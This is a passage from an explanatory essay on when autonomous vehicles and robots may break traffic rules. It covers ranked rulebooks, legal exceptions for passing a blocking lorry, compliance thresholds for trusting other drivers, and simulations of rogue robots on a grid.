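A driver crossing at the lorry needs 150 metres of clear road but can see only 60, and so risks meeting an oncoming car in the 90 metres out of sight. A car takes 4.5 seconds to cover that stretch. If one comes every ten minutes on average, as it might at night, the chance that one is there is about 0.75%, compared with about 14% if one comes every 30 seconds. A non-deterministic law could therefore allow the crossing at night and forbid it during the day.

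A risk that is acceptable for one driver may be unacceptable when many drivers take it. If a hundred drivers took the 0.75% risk in one night, at least one would probably meet an oncoming car.

Whether other drivers can foresee the exception depends on how the law defines a quiet road. If the law sets fixed hours, an oncoming driver knows when to be careful. If each car estimates the traffic for itself, the oncoming driver can't tell what the car behind the lorry has estimated.

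### Ranking the rules

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they developed for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by importance. Each rule gives every possible course of events a score, which is zero for full compliance and higher for more serious violations. A speed limit could score the time a car spends above it. A rule against hitting people could score the kinetic energy transferred to them, so braking would lower the score even if the car couldn't avoid a collision.

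One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that it violates less. When the rules form a single list, this works like alphabetical order. The planner compares two options on the top rule and moves to the next only if they tie. Minimum-violation planning searches for the option that comes first in this order. It rules out no option, so there is always a best one, even when every option breaks some rule.

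Suppose an oncoming car is 100 metres away when our car reaches the lorry. The rules run from most important on the left to least important on the right:

| | Collision | Blocked | Time over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the lorry | No | Yes | 0 s | Indefinite |
| Cross immediately | Yes, unless someone brakes | No | 6 s | 0 s |
| Let the oncoming car pass, then cross | No | No | 6 s | About 5 s |

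The car chooses the third option because it is as good as staying put at avoiding collisions and better on the next rule. If the designer ranked the rule against crossing the centre line above the rule against getting blocked, the car would stay behind the lorry indefinitely.

Censi and colleagues showed how much the order of the rules matters by having a planner for a Renault Zoe pass a stationary vehicle. With lane keeping ranked above clearance, the car stayed in its lane and passed closer than the clearance rule required. With the order reversed, it crossed the lane boundary to leave more room.

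In another test, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and the car could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane because that gave it more distance to brake. When the rulebook ranked at-fault collisions as worse, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way. The second ranking protects the driver who relied on the lane rule, but the collision happens at a higher speed.

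Other road users can predict what such a car will do only if they know how it ranks its rules. Censi and colleagues want national or global regulations, set after public discussion, to decide the rules and priorities that concern safety and liability. They would leave the rest to manufacturers, which gives manufacturers useful freedom but means that two makes of car might pass the same lorry differently. The full list of rules, which would include one against scaring farm animals, would also be long. Their own cars used about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200.

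*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) makes predictability an explicit part of a rulebook. It sorts 19 rules into groups. One group, "social interpretability", contains rules that make a car easier for others to predict. The default ranking agreed with people's preferences between pairs of trajectories about 81% of the time, close to the median rate of about 84% at which individual judges agreed with the overall verdict.

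When pedestrians came close to the car in one scene, the default ranking favoured moving away from them, but most people preferred the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues therefore let designers move predictability up the ranking in particular situations, such as dense traffic. This fits the scene better, but to predict the car, other road users must also know how it has classified the situation.

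Small details in how designers define a rule also matter. When Chang and colleagues checked only whether the car's centre, rather than its whole body, was on the correct side of the road, agreement with people fell to 79%. If our lorry were a 2-metre-wide van, a passing car would be 0.8 metres over the line while its centre was still on its own side. This would not count as a violation under the looser definition, but an oncoming driver would still have to avoid the car.

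A planner that looks further ahead needs fewer exceptions. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car overtaking a long truck while approaching a traffic sign. A planner with a short horizon detects the problem only when the car is too close to the sign to avoid breaking the rule. The paper's planner learns not to begin overtaking there. Computation speed also matters. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) and *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) both address planning with ranked rules.

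Bench-Capon and Modgil argue in *When and How to Violate Norms* that agents should reason about the values behind rules, since no list of exceptions can cover everything. For example, bollards that keep vehicles out of a park protect the people in it, but they also block an ambulance when someone there has a heart attack. In their traffic example, which is close to ours, a driver faces a stationary obstacle and an oncoming car, and both drivers can stop. If the first driver stops, only progress suffers. If the first driver pulls out, the cars collide head-on unless the other driver gets out of the way. They conclude that most people would wait when a car is coming and pull out when none is.

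Bench-Capon and Modgil also note that a reckless driver could pull out anyway, assuming that the other driver is less reckless. That is usually safe, but if lorries blocked both lanes at slightly different points, both drivers could assume this and crash. Bench-Capon and Modgil think it may be useful for agents to hold somewhat different values, which would make such encounters even harder to predict.

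### Writing the exception into the rule

Manufacturers may not invent their own exceptions. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping systems, discussed in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), requires the systems to comply with the traffic rules of the country where they operate. An exception in those rules is lawful and easier for other drivers to know about.

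*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a framework by Manas and Paschke that covers almost exactly our case. The framework's base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and a further layer permits crossing it to pass a stalled vehicle if the driver does so cautiously. The framework expresses both the rule and the exception in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when, so software can check whether a car that crossed the line had a valid excuse.

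Someone still has to define caution. For the lorry, it might mean driving past at 5 m/s, and only when the car can see 150 metres of empty road. An oncoming driver who knows this rule and sees the lorry can work out where a car might appear and how fast it will be going. The driver may not know how far the other car can see, but a fixed distance at least limits what it may do.

Some machine-readable formats have no place for exceptions. *DriveCombo* (2026) converts traffic rules into short records for testing AI models. Its record for "no overtaking at a solid yellow centreline" has fields for the action, whether it is forbidden, and any numerical limits, but none for exceptions. The record also does not specify whether passing a parked vehicle counts as overtaking. These gaps are acceptable in a benchmark, but a car that took its rules from such records could not determine when it may pass.

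In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) aimed for one set of rules that both people and cars can use. They wrote junction rules from the British Highway Code in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program can translate into logic. In their simulation, monitoring agents log apparent violations, and validators then decide which are punishable and which fall under an exception. Sharing one set of rules would help people predict what cars will do, but people would still have to remember the exceptions.

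### How much compliance makes reliance worthwhile

An oncoming driver has to decide how far to trust the centre line, given that somebody might be on the wrong side of it. The two drivers on the unmarked road needed 91% compliance with their scores of 1 and −10. More generally, say that relying on the rule gains *g* if the other driver complies and costs *c* if not, while full caution yields 0. If the other driver complies with probability *p*, reliance earns *pg* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This is positive only if

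*p* > *c* / (*c* + *g*)

With *c* = 100 and *g* = 1, compliance has to exceed 100/101, or about 99%.

Drivers can also rely on a rule partially. Covering the brake when approaching a bend might reduce a driver's gain from 1 to 0.9 and the loss from 100 to 20. Relying on the rule in this way is worthwhile once compliance exceeds 20/20.9, or about 96%. In general, a precaution that reduces the gain by *k* when others comply and the loss by *s* when they don't is worthwhile as long as compliance is below *s*/(*s* + *k*). Here *k* is 0.1 and *s* is 80, so covering the brake is better than complete trust until compliance reaches about 99.9%.

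Where violations happen also matters. If drivers meet a car on the wrong side in 0.5% of encounters, and these cars could appear anywhere, drivers who always trust the rule average 0.995 − 0.5, or about 0.5 points per encounter. If the same number of violations happen only beside visible obstructions, which account for 5% of encounters, drivers can be fully cautious there and trust the rule everywhere else. They then average 0.95 points, nearly twice as much, because they can see where violations might occur.

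### Six kinds of rogue robot

So far, the agents have had good reasons for breaking rules. Southey simulated robots that broke them through malfunction, malice or greed. Each run put one rogue among eight law-abiding robots on a grid of 48 by 48 points, under a slightly modified version of Shoham and Tennenholtz's law for lanes and cells. It lasted 10 million steps. Robots that collided shared a point briefly and carried on, so collisions did no damage. The averages are per law-abiding robot:

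| Rogue | Behaviour | Goals reached | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63,402 | 0 |
| Chaotic | Moves at random | 63,329 | 6,022 |
| Corpse | Obeys, but often stops for about 50 steps | 60,712 | 0 |
| Anarchist | Sits on a four-way junction | 1 | 0 |
| Stalker | Chases other robots to hit them | 63,292 | 12,063 |
| Cutthroat | Takes the shortest path regardless | 63,300 | 2,004 |
| Gentleman | Takes the shortest path unless it might hit someone | 63,377 | 0 |

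The Anarchist did by far the most damage, although it hardly moved and hit no other robots. Within 300 steps, every other robot had tried to pass through its junction and got stuck. Like the parked lorry, it blocked the others because the law gave them no way round. With the Corpse, the others reached only about 4% fewer goals, because it always started moving again. A robot that broke down permanently on a junction could presumably do as much harm as the Anarchist.

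The Stalker's collision count is unreliable. Southey also reports that one robot in those runs had 1,169,090 collisions. Since every collision involves two robots, the eight victims should have averaged well over 100,000 each, not 12,063.

The Gentleman is the most awkward case for a law's designer. It reached 313,870 goals without colliding, nearly five times as many as a law-abiding robot. The Cutthroat, which ignored everyone, reached only about 1% more. The Gentleman averaged 32 steps per goal, compared with 158 for law-abiding robots. Two random points on the grid are roughly 32 steps apart, so the Gentleman lost almost no time avoiding others. The law was not stable in Tennenholtz's sense, because a robot could gain by breaking it while the others obeyed.

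The Gentleman succeeded because the other robots were predictable. Before each move, it marked the points that nearby robots might occupy next and avoided them. A law-abiding robot in the middle of a lane can only move forward or stop, so it blocks at most two points, while a robot free to move in any direction could block five. If every robot became a Gentleman, each would have more points to avoid and would wait more often. The grid was also nearly empty, with one robot for every 256 points, so the advantage might be smaller in heavier traffic. Tesla's rolling stops worked on a similar principle.

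Southey proposed repairs but did not simulate them, so we don't know how well they work:

- **Flexible laws.** A blocked robot could ignore the one-way rule and escape, but most of the law's guarantees would then disappear.
- **Cautious flexibility.** A robot that has waited longer than it ever should leaves its lane, avoids others as the Gentleman does, and takes the shortest way back to its route.
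- **A central authority.** It could punish rogues, or tell the other robots where they are.

Cautious flexibility looks like the best answer to the Anarchist, and it is close to what a sensible driver does at the lorry. It becomes riskier when several robots leave their lanes at once, because each relies on the others being predictable. Southey notes that the robots could allow for every possible move, which prevents collisions but can cause deadlock, or estimate which moves are likely, which sometimes leads to collisions. Cautious flexibility also does little about a Stalker, which keeps moving. An authority that announced the Stalker's position would help more, if the designer can provide one.

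### Noticing a violation in time

No authority warns cars on public roads about rule-breakers, so the cars must detect them themselves. The set-based software tested near Munich reacts only after a visible violation, and an earlier warning would leave more room to brake. According to Manas and colleagues, Gressenbuch and Althoff trained a neural network to predict whether another driver is about to break a rule, based on measures of how comfortably the driver is complying. In tests on highway data, it improved predictions of illegal lane changes and similar events.

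For instance, a car 20 metres from a stop line and travelling at 15 m/s has not broken any rule yet, but it would have to brake at 5.6 m/s² to stop at the line, much harder than drivers normally brake. A car on the main road could therefore start slowing down before the first car crosses the line.

A detector also has to check whether a rule applies. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) does this for a self-driving car's own actions. Its check for giving way to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users first determines whether the car has to yield, then records a violation only if it does and the proposed action would not slow it down as required. The same approach would help with the lorry, because software that checked only for cars crossing the line would report every driver who went round the lorry properly.

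Manas and colleagues suggest that cars could announce lawful but unexpected manoeuvres, for example on an external display. Oncoming drivers would have to see the display before the car pulled out around the lorry, but the lorry might be hiding it. The car could instead edge out slowly with its indicator on, giving both drivers time to see each other while the car can still pull back in.
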